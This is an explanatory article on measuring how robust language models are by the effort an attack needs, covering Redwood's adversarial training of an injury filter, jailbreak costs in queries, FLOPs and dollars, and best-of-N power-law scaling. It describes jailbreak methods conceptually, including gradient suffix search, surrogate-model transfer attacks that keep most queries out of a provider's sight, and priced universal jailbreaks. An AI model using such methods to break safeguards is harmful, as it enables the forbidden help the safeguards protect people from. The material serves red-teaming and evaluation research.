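# Attacker effort as a measure of AI robustness, and how it scales with compute

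## Why measure the effort an attack takes instead of how often it succeeds?

Attacker effort measures how robust an AI system is by the hours, queries, computation or money an attacker uses before making it fail. Researchers more often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted targets on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. But two systems with the same success rate can take very different amounts of effort to break.

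Most of the research concerns language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a request. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In prompt injection, the attacker need not talk to the model. They hide instructions in something the model will read on its user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow those instead of doing the user's task.

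To find such failures before attackers do, a developer can use a red team, which is a group of people or programs that attack the system to learn where it breaks. The developer can then use adversarial training, which means adding the successful attacks to the training data with correct responses and training the model again. Any red-team result depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can access and can change. For example, an attacker with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can calculate which changes to an input will help, while an attacker with only a chat window has to guess.

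A typical test starts from a list of forbidden requests. The tester allows the attack a limited number of queries per request, perhaps ten, and counts the requests that the model complies with at least once. If the model complies with 60 of 200 requests, the attack success rate is 30%.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use an example in *Risk Under Pressure* to show what the success rate leaves out. Someone asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. The first model writes it immediately, while the second refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten queries, both models have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as many queries. With a budget of nine, the rates are 100% and 0%, and the second model looks completely secure even though it would fail on the next query. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how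 many queries the tester allows.

Low scores can mislead for the same reason. Designers of several defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing against fixed collections of existing attacks. In 2025 work cited by Ehghaghi and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defenses with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the particular defense they face. Success rates rose above 90% against the same defenses because the attackers put in more work.

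### Work factor and effort to breach

Security engineers call the effort needed to get around a protection its work factor. The designer compares this effort with the resources of the likely attacker. The idea came from physical security, and by 1975 writers on computer security were discussing how far it applied to their field.

The work factor is sometimes easy to calculate. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. A person typing one guess every five seconds would need more than 26 days to try them all, which may be protection enough, but a computer trying a million passwords a second would need less than half a second. The work factor is therefore meaningful only relative to the attacker's resources.

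The work factor of most protections can't be calculated this way. Attackers break them by finding a mistake in how they were built, and nobody can reliably predict how long that search will take. This is true of language models too. They have no finite list of keys to try, so in practice measuring the work factor means having people or programs attack a model and recording how much effort they use.

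In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) drew on reliability engineering to consider how security could be measured statistically. Official security ratings of the time, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", graded the safeguards that went into a system, but a higher grade did not guarantee fewer breaches. Reliability engineers, by contrast, could describe how a machine behaves in use with the probability distribution of its time to failure.

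Time is the wrong variable for measuring security against deliberate attacks. A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, however weak it is. A bribe takes no time to offer, and its chance of success depends on its size. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time, the variable reliability engineers use, with effort. Their broad notion of effort included money, elapsed time, the attacker's ability and experience, and even hours spent practicing on another system beforehand.

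Let E be the effort that the next breach will require. It is a random quantity, since nobody knows it in advance. The security function is then

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system is still unbroken after an attacker has spent e. Its complement, F(e) = 1 − R(e), is the probability that the breach has come by then. Averaged over a set of targets, F(e) is just the attack success rate at budget e. A published success rate is therefore one point on a curve. In the two-model example, one curve jumps to 100% at the first query and the other at the tenth, and a tester who looks only at ten queries sees them where they coincide.

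The shape of the curve depends on the hazard rate, h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E. This is roughly the chance that a system that has held out so far will be breached by the next unit of effort. The simplest assumption is that h is constant, which makes E exponentially distributed, but Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons to doubt it. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which should lower the hazard as effort increases, but they also learn from their failures, which should raise it. These effects might cancel, but only experiments could show whether they do. It was also unclear whether unlimited effort guarantees a breach, meaning that R(e) falls to zero, and whether many small attacks are equivalent to one large attack of the same total effort.

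To estimate the risk of a breach this year, a system's owner needs to know both how breaches depend on effort and how much effort attackers will spend over the year. Littlewood and colleagues studied only the first. They thought it more natural to treat resistance to a given amount of effort as a property of the system. The effort attackers will spend varies with the setting and is hard to find out.

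They admitted that they were far from a theory that could assign numbers to real systems, and the next step was to see whether anyone could gather the data. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a pilot experiment on that question. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) then ran two experiments, reported in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, on the practical problems of measuring how much effort attackers put in and what they gain.

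### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made an early attempt to apply this kind of measure to language models in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The paper addresses settings in which a single failure could be catastrophic, so good average performance is not enough. As a harmless stand-in for such a setting, it uses a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to anyone. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

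A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a much smaller classifier, with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that each one contained an injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold and drew another. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through. The team set a strict threshold of around 0.2%, which rejected roughly a quarter of harmless passages, but human raters still found the surviving sentences about as good as unfiltered ones.

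Adversarial training went through three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would score as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the third, Redwood gave the contractors an improved interface that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score. Clicking a word opened a menu of plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The three rounds yielded 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training passages. Each time, the team removed an equal number of ordinary passages, so that a larger training set could not explain any improvement.

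The team then timed the contractors' work. Contractors clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five idle minutes. Each day, the team randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without telling them which one. Other contractors confirmed that the submitted passages contained injuries. The team divided total working time by the number of successful attacks to get the minutes per classifier failure. A smaller experiment measured the same thing for contractors working without the tools.

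| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per failure, with tools (95% interval) | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes per failure, without tools (95% interval) | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The reported doubling holds up. The ratio is 2.0 with the tools and 2.2 without them, though the second figure is imprecise, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

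Adversarial training did not measurably change the ordinary failure rate. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two of them before adversarial training and two after. They also estimated that the rate at which the complete system would let an injury through fell from 3.0 to 2.2 per 100,000 sentences, but the error bars are too wide for the difference to be meaningful.

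Part of the problem is that two misses are too few to estimate the failure rate well. By the usual calculation for rare events, a count of two is compatible with true rates that differ by a factor of about thirty. Finding more misses is slow. At 3 per 100,000, someone would have to read about 33,000 of the system's sentences to expect one failure, which would take about ninety hours at ten seconds a sentence. A contractor who went looking for a failure found one in 13 minutes. The two searches aren't quite comparable, because contractors could edit the passages freely and were not limited to what the story generator was likely to write. But an attacker has the same freedom, and that is where the training made a difference.

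An attack success rate with a generous budget would not have shown the difference either, because contractors could break both classifiers if they kept trying. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate was constant. A contractor with the tools would then have had a 90% chance of finding a failure within half an hour before the training and a 68% chance after it. Over an eight-hour day, both chances would have been practically 100%.

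It is harder to say how much robustness the extra minutes represent. In one researcher's blind ratings of ten passages per classifier, failures tended to be milder after training. The worst passage against the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the final one only hinted that somebody's father had already died. If contractors were spending twice as long to find milder failures, the doubling understates the gain in robustness.

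Other evidence is less favorable to the classifier. Members of the Redwood team used different tactics with the same tool and got more blatant injuries past it. After publication, one of them produced a flagrant example in about 40 minutes. The classifier had trained on the contractors' kind of attack, so it may partly have learned their habits, and a newcomer with different habits might not need twice as long. The project fell well short of its goal of building a filter that never let an injury through.

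The 26 minutes also cover only a contractor's time at the keyboard, not the engineering that went into the tools. Nor do they reflect the attacker's ability, whereas the effort variable in *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* includes education, skill and experience. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the computation an attack uses, which suits automated attacks, while tests of deployed systems often count expert hours. The measure therefore first raises the question of how to count effort, and whether one unit can work for such different attackers.

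The second is whether defenders can make the effort an attack takes grow faster than attackers' means. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have, and need not make them impossible. That works only if the resources required stay ahead of those attackers can gather, and Redwood's results give some cause for worry. An unaided contractor needed 20 minutes to break the original classifier. After three rounds of adversarial training, a contractor with the new tools needed 26 minutes to break the final one, six minutes more.

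## How is an attacker's effort counted?

Redwood Research could measure effort in minutes because people carried out the attacks. When programs carry them out, researchers count queries to the target model, computation used, or dollars spent. Each unit leaves out something another includes, and the choice of unit can change which attack or model looks better.

### Hours and queries

An hour of work achieves more with good tools, as it did for Redwood's contractors, and skill can matter even more. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, built a collection of 67 known jailbreak techniques that an attacker can combine. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer choose 500 more. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields, four concerning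 weapons and one concerning cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2% and 46% were. An attacker with the expert's experience who tried combinations one at a time would therefore need about 12 times fewer trials to find a universal one against Grok than an attacker choosing at random, and about 26 times fewer against Gemini.

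Queries are easier to compare. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that queries to the target should be the main unit of effort for attacks on models whose weights are secret. Every such attack has to make queries and anyone can count them, whereas the computation inside a closed model is usually unknown. Queries are also scarce, because providers limit them and may suspend accounts that send suspicious requests.

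He et al. gave eleven attacks the same budgets. With five calls per request to the model Llama-3.1-8B, an attack in which a second language model searches for better prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and an attack that makes random changes to the request succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, the random attack succeeded more often, on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5%.

But counting calls to the target leaves out work done elsewhere. One attack reached an average success rate of 98.7% with only 3.9 calls per request, but it first had a separate model rewrite its prompts many times. A hand-written template succeeded on 62% of requests with one call each, which doesn't include the time spent devising it. An attacker with the target's weights can do even more work that this count misses. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) describes a method that needs about two queries per success, and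 also reports its FLOPs and running time because the number of queries doesn't reflect the computation done inside the model.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls for another reason: each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. They give an immediate success a score of 1, and a success after K additional calls a score of

1 − 0.2(K/N)²,

where N is the largest number of additional calls allowed. The 0.2 is their choice, not an estimate of how often providers catch attackers. For one attack, the success rates against three models fell from 17%, 31% and 60% to 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. That is exactly a fifth each time, as if every success had used the whole budget, so the score added no information about which successes came early. The argument about detection also fails for a gradient attack, one of the types they tested, if the attacker runs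 it on their own copy of the model. No provider is watching those calls.

### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues convert all the work done by an attack's programs into FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model with N parameters and a text of L tokens, one forward pass, the calculation that turns input into output, takes roughly

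C ≈ 2NL

An attacker's effort can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A forward pass uses about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters uses 2 × 7 billion × 250 = 3.5 trillion FLOPs, or 3.5 TFLOPs, to process 250 tokens. An attack that needs gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, also needs a backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

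An attack proceeds in steps. At each step it sends the target a prompt, and a separate model, the judge, decides whether the response is harmful. The cost of a step is the sum

c = target + attacker model + gradient search + judge,

where any part that an attack doesn't use costs nothing. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks:

- The template attack puts the request into a ready-made framing chosen at random from eight. It pays only for the target and the judge.
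- The attacker-model attack has a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite the prompt after seeing the target's response and the judge's verdict.
- The gradient attack requires the target's weights. It appends a short string to the request and, at each step, tests 128 changes to the string. The search costs (128 + 3) × 2NL, where L is the length of the request plus the string, and the 3 covers the backward pass and overhead.

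With 100 tokens of text, each step of the search takes 183 TFLOPs on a 7-billion-parameter model, about fifty times as much compute as generating a 250-token answer. If effort were measured in queries, this step would count the same as one attempt with a template.

An attack's FLOP count is the same on any machine, while its running time depends heavily on the hardware and on how the programmer uses it. Anyone who knows the hardware can convert FLOPs into electricity, running time or money. But the total doesn't show whether an attacker can run the steps in parallel or has enough memory, or what access the attack requires. Someone without the model's weights can't run the gradient attack directly, however much computation they have.

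The framework then plots success against computation. For each budget of λ steps, R(λ) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds, and C̄(λ) is the average number of FLOPs it uses per request. The attack stops at its first success, so easy requests add little to the average, while requests on which it fails add the FLOPs of all λ steps. The points (C̄(λ), R(λ)) form the risk-compute curve.

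Ehghaghi and colleagues summarize the curve in two ways. One is the compute to 50% risk,

C@0.5 = the smallest C̄(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5.

This is an average over all requests, including failures, so at a success rate of exactly 50%, each success takes twice the average effort. *TRACE* (2026) instead divides the average effort by the success rate, which gives the effort per successful jailbreak. It then divides that by the same figure for the undefended model to show how much effort a defense adds.

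Ehghaghi and colleagues record an attack's cost as infinite if it doesn't reach a 50% success rate within the ten steps they allow. The actual cost is known only to be higher than what they measured, which statisticians call a right-censored observation. This cutoff can give attacks with similar success rates very different recorded costs. Against one version of the model Tulu3, they recorded a cost of 52.4 TFLOPs for templates, which succeeded on 50% of requests, and an infinite cost for the attacker model, which succeeded on 42%.

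Ten steps is also short for a gradient attack; Menon and Cheng allowed theirs 250. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) ran an attack against 40 models until it succeeded on every prompt. The hardest prompt took between 6 and 926 rounds, depending on the model, and more than 30 rounds for 30 of the models.

The other summary, average efficiency, can still be calculated in such cases. Ehghaghi and colleagues define it as the area under the risk-compute curve divided by the total computation. That would give the curve's average height, a fraction without units, but their published values are in success per TFLOP, so they must have divided by computation once more. A higher value means more success for the same computation. On the version of Tulu3 just mentioned, the gradient and attacker-model attacks both have infinite cost to 50%, but the attacker-model attack is seven times as efficient.

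### What ten models cost to break

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models from the Tulu3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used two standard sets of forbidden requests, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100), and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The table gives the HarmBench results for nine of the models as TFLOPs to 50% risk, with the attack success rate after ten steps in parentheses.

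| Model | Gradient | Attacker model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu3-8B, SFT | ∞ (31%) | ∞ (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu3-8B, DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu3-8B, RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
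| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | ∞ (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

All three attacks succeed on every request to the base version of Tulu3, which has had no training as an assistant, but the gradient attack takes more than six times as much effort as the template attack. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four types of attack by computation and also found that prompting attacks were more efficient than optimization attacks.

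The other three versions of Tulu3 come from successive stages of its later training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check. The model was hardest to break after SFT, when the template attack took 52.4 TFLOPs, compared with 40.9 after DPO and 25.7 after RLVR. All three versions are the same size, so a query takes about the same compute on each, and the decrease means that the attack needed fewer attempts. The developer's final version was therefore not the most robust, though the success rates of 50%, 67% and 90% already show that.

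Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The training increased the effort needed for the attacker-model attack by 43% and for template attacks by 16%, but it made the gradient attack easier, raising its success rate from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while gradient attacks produce strings unlike anything a person would write.

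The protection also varied by subject. With templates, breaking the SafeRL model took about five times as much effort for harassment, the hardest of HarmBench's categories, as for cybercrime, the easiest. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack was more efficient against the SafeRL model than against the original. An average across categories therefore overstates the effort an attacker needs for cybercrime.

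JailbreakBench gave almost the same ranking of models, although its categories differed by about a factor of three. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent tests would give, because the two sets share some requests and the study used the same judge and cost formula for both.

All these attacks take little effort in absolute terms. Running a gradient-based attack on the 200 HarmBench requests took three to ten hours on a single graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. That would not deter anyone who had the model's weights.

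### Larger models and the judge's bill

The largest difference in the study concerns model size. The gradient attack took 20 times as much effort on Qwen2.5-7B as on Qwen2.5-0.5B, while the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that already require a lot of effort, but hardly at all against those that require little.

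The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so by the formula each forward pass takes 14 times as much compute, even if the model is no harder to fool. If running the target accounted for all of the attacker's compute, a 20-fold rise in that compute would mean only 20/14, or about 1.4, times as many steps. The attacker does have to spend the extra compute per pass, but so does every ordinary user of the larger model.

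The judge complicates this because it uses about the same compute whatever the size of the target. It was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and the paper gives its average input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. By the formula, that is at least 29 TFLOPs per call. But the total for templates on the Tulu3 base model is 9.2 TFLOPs, which has to include at least one judge call per request. Subtracting about 3 TFLOPs for the target's answer leaves at most about 6 for the judge, so the published totals must be based on a judge that uses less compute than the one the paper describes.

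The table below uses that figure and the paper's typical lengths of 250 tokens for an answer and 100 tokens for the text that the gradient attack works on. Compute is in TFLOPs.

| | Gradient | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on the 0.5B model | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| One attempt on the 7B model | 192.9 | 9.5 |
| Rise in cost per attempt | 10× | 1.5× |
| Reported rise in cost to 50% risk | 20× | 2.8× |
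| Implied rise in number of attempts | 2.0× | 1.8× |

By this estimate, either attack needs about twice as many attempts to break the larger model. Model size seemed to barely affect templates because the judge used most of their compute on the small model. Without the judge, both attacks would take roughly 25 to 30 times more compute on the larger model. The estimate is rough because the lengths vary from run to run, but a judge that used less compute would not restore a gap anywhere near 20 to 2.8.

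The success rates are better evidence that model size matters more against the gradient attack than against templates. After ten steps, the gradient attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the small model and 73% of requests to the large one, while the success rate for templates fell only from 99% to 94%.

Whether the judge's computation should count as attacker effort depends on the attack. The attacker-model attack uses the judge's verdict to write its next prompt, so the judge is part of the attack. Template attacks use the verdict only to decide when to stop, and a person who wants one answer can read the response instead. He et al. record judge calls separately and leave them out of the budget. That seems better, since readers can add the calls back for attacks that include the judge.

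### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker without the target's weights can run a gradient attack on a different model, called a surrogate, and send the resulting text to the target. Using a small surrogate also saves computation, because a step of gradient search on a model with 0.5 billion parameters takes one-sixteenth as much computation as on one with 8 billion.

Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The attacks succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose over the first few steps on Qwen2.5-0.5B and then leveled off. It never came close to 50%, so the effort required is recorded as infinite.

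The surrogate attack on Qwen3-8B was still efficient while it was making progress, averaging almost four times the efficiency of the direct gradient attack on Qwen2.5-7B. It may be worthwhile for an attacker who needs only a few successes and doesn't mind which requests they are for. How much computation it saves is unknown, because the study has no direct gradient attack on Qwen3-8B to compare it with. The paper is also inconsistent about which model was the surrogate. It is Tulu3-8B-DPO in the description of the setup but the small Qwen model throughout the results. Tulu3-8B-DPO is as large as the target, so using it would have saved no computation.

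A surrogate also lets the attacker do nearly all the work in private and contact the target only at the end, so a count of queries to the target would miss most of the effort. A provider looking for repeated suspicious requests would find few.

### Prices in dollars

Money can combine computation, queries and wages in one figure, and an attacker with a budget has to plan around that figure. But it also depends on things unrelated to the model's defenses. If a provider halves its prices, the queries in an attack cost half as much, although the model is no easier to fool.

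Published prices also differ in what they cover. *The Trojan Example* (2025) puts the price of an attack on GPT-4o at less than two cents, almost all of it fees for five queries to the target. That covers one attempt to get an answer to a single request, so the average cost per success is higher whenever some attempts fail.

Timm and colleagues estimated the price of a universal jailbreak, which an attacker can reuse. They put it at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their formula is roughly

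cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried.

A correction raises the effort count when the successful combinations are nearly the same, because ten versions of one idea are harder to come across than ten separate ideas.

The number of queries per combination depends on how the attacker tests them. Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and otherwise runs it on another 95, for 103 in total, to confirm that it works reliably. If one combination in ten passes the first check, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination. Without that check, every combination would take 103. In the fields where the team found universal jailbreaks, skipping the check multiplied the effort required by between about five and eleven. Two attackers with the same tools can therefore need very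 different amounts of effort to break the same model, depending only on how sensibly they test.

The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported the cost as "more than $14,200" rather than infinite. This uses the standard statistical rule that if none of n random trials succeeds, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A lower limit on the cost is more informative than infinity, but it mostly reflects the size of the test. The same figure appears for both models in all five fields, and for Grok and Gemini in biology.

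The limit also applies only to an attacker who searches this collection of techniques at random. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because running them on so many combinations would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so $14,200 is not a minimum price for every attacker.

The prices also exclude preparation. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else the figures are useful only for comparing models. Someone starting from nothing would first have to collect the techniques, adapt them and write software to combine them. An attacker who gets a working jailbreak from someone else can skip even the $58 search.

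## How does success grow as an attacker makes more attempts?

Timm and colleagues priced a jailbreak by the number of random combinations an attacker would have to try before one worked. The same reasoning applied to a single forbidden request gives the simplest curve of success against effort. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

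1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and 95% within 3,000. The mean number of attempts needed is 1/p = 1,000. The median is only about 693 (where 0.999^k reaches one half), because a few unlucky attackers who need several thousand attempts raise the mean. An attacker who has already failed 1,000 times still needs another 1,000 attempts on average, because the chance of success on each attempt stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this constant hazard rate would hold in practice.

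### A power law across many targets

If every request in a test had the same p, the average success rate would follow this curve too, and the share of unbroken requests would halve every 693 attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found much slower progress. Their attack sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works, and they allowed it up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests from HarmBench. For most models the average success rate after k attempts roughly followed

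−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. At high success rates, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken: at 95% success, for example, it is 0.051. Under a power law like this one, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by the same factor.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) lists the fitted constants for six models of that period. The table gives the number of attempts the attack needs to reach a given average success rate, calculated from those constants.

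| Model | b | Attempts for 50% success | Attempts for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.448 | 20 | 1,300 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 29 | 1,300 |
| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 67 | 7,800 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 170 | 71,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.303 | 1,400 | 680,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 5,500 | 8.7 million |

Estimates above 10,000 attempts are extrapolations, and the fits are only approximate even below that. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the formula gives 55% success at 10,000 attempts, while Hughes and colleagues observed 50%. Still, the pattern is very different from that of a single target with one fixed p. Going from a 50% to a 90% chance of success takes between 46 and about 1,600 times as many attempts here, compared with 3.3 times as many for the single target.

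The gap between two models can also be much wider at one success rate than at another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needs 2.5 times as many attempts as GPT-4o to reach 50%, and nine times as many to reach 90%.

### Where the power law comes from

Schaeffer and colleagues found that each individual request did follow the simple formula, with the chance that every attempt failed falling exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The power law appeared only when they averaged across requests.

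When targets differ in difficulty, the hazard rate for the whole set falls as attempts accumulate, even if it is constant for each target. Suppose half of the targets have p = 0.1 and the other half p = 0.0001. After 100 attempts per target, the attacker has broken practically all of the first half and 1% of the second, for an average of 50.5%. The next 100 attempts per target add only half a percentage point, because practically all of the easy targets are already broken. The rate falls even when attackers don't try their best ideas first.

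With only two kinds of target, the curve eventually becomes exponential again. A lasting power law needs ever more resistant targets, in the right proportions. Let f(p) be the probability density of p across targets. The average success rate is then

1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved two theorems about it. By the first, a power law in f near zero is sufficient for a power law in attempts. If, for constants b > 0 and C > 0,

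f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1) as p approaches 0,

then, for large k,

−log(average success rate) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The second theorem is the converse: the power law in f is also necessary. If −log(average success rate) ≈ A·k^(−b) for large k, then

f(p) ≈ (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) as p approaches 0.

This direction needs some mild conditions, among them that no fixed share of the targets has p exactly equal to zero.

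This is because the targets that survive k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Integrating f from 0 to 1/k gives their share as (C/b)·k^(−b), which has the same exponent as the theorem. The theorem's constant is different because the chance of surviving k attempts falls gradually as p increases, instead of dropping sharply at p = 1/k.

The easiest case to work out is one where p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then f(p) = 1 and b = 1. The average failure rate is

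∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

so the average success rate is k/(k + 1). It reaches 50% after one attempt, 90% after nine and 99% after 99. A single target with p = 0.5 also has a 50% success rate on the first attempt, but the attacker needs only seven attempts to reach 99%.

Llama 3 8B was an exception because its −log success rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the absence of very resistant requests, since the attack succeeded on every request within the budget.

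The exponent b depends on the list of requests as well as on the model. Adding fifty nearly unbreakable requests to the list would change b even if the model stayed the same. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws are common partly because people who design benchmarks choose problems with a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers take more interest in data that show such patterns.

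### Why the average effort can be infinite

The theorems have an awkward consequence for anyone who reports average effort. It is a deduction, not an experimental finding. A target with success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so the mean over all targets is the integral of f(p)/p. Near zero, up to some small δ, this integral is

∫₀^δ (1/p)·C·p^(b−1) dp = C ∫₀^δ p^(b−2) dp.

If b > 1, it is finite and equals C·δ^(b−1)/(b − 1). If b is 1 or less, it is infinite. In the uniform case, for example, the attacker succeeds against half of the targets on the first attempt and 90% within nine, yet the mean number of attempts is infinite. All six models in the table have b below 0.5.

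Every test caps the number of attempts, so the recorded mean is always finite, but it depends on the cap. When b is below 1, the average number of attempts per target with a cap of N grows roughly as N^(1−b). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exponent, raising the cap tenfold would make the reported average nearly five times as high for the same model. The average computation per request in Ehghaghi and colleagues' work has the same weakness.

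The median number of attempts is safer because extending the test can't change it once more than half of the targets have been broken. The same is true of the number of attempts needed to break 75% or 90% of targets, provided the test ran long enough to reach that point. If it didn't, the tester can still report a lower limit, as Timm and colleagues did for prices.

### Forecasting from small samples

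Running 10,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at the end of the test, after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. Their forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

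Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p and calculate the curve from that. A request with no successes in 1,000 attempts might have p = 0.0005 or p = 0.0000005, so their method chooses a distribution that puts the right share of requests in the range too small to measure, rather than guessing a value for each one. In tests on artificial data, where they knew the true exponent, this reduced the relative error in b by about a factor of ten. Fitting a line to the average curve would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to match it. This saving has yet to be shown on real attacks, and the two methods agreed less well on the jailbreak data than on mathematics problems.

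Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, did test forecasts on real attacks. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density near zero is proportional to p^(α−1). The parameter α therefore plays the role of b. From the success rate S(n) after n attempts, they predict

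S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n))·(n/N)^α.

For instance, if attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts each and α = 0.4, the forecast success rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts per request had an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

Like He and colleagues, they found that the attack that works better with few attempts is not always the better one with many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random-alteration attack succeeded less often at first than an attack that uses a trained model to write additions to the prompt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. Success grows slowly when α is small, so an attack that starts badly can overtake one that starts well but has a smaller α.

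### Does the power law continue?

A forecast to ten times the tested budget can be accurate even if the power law is only approximately right. Forecasts much further out, and the claim that the mean is infinite, depend on extremely resistant targets, which tests measure least accurately.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derived a condition under which the power law must end. Suppose that even the most resistant target has some chance p_min of giving way. If the share of targets close to this minimum follows a power law, the average failure rate for large k is

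constant × k^(−ν)·e^(−μk), where μ = −log(1 − p_min).

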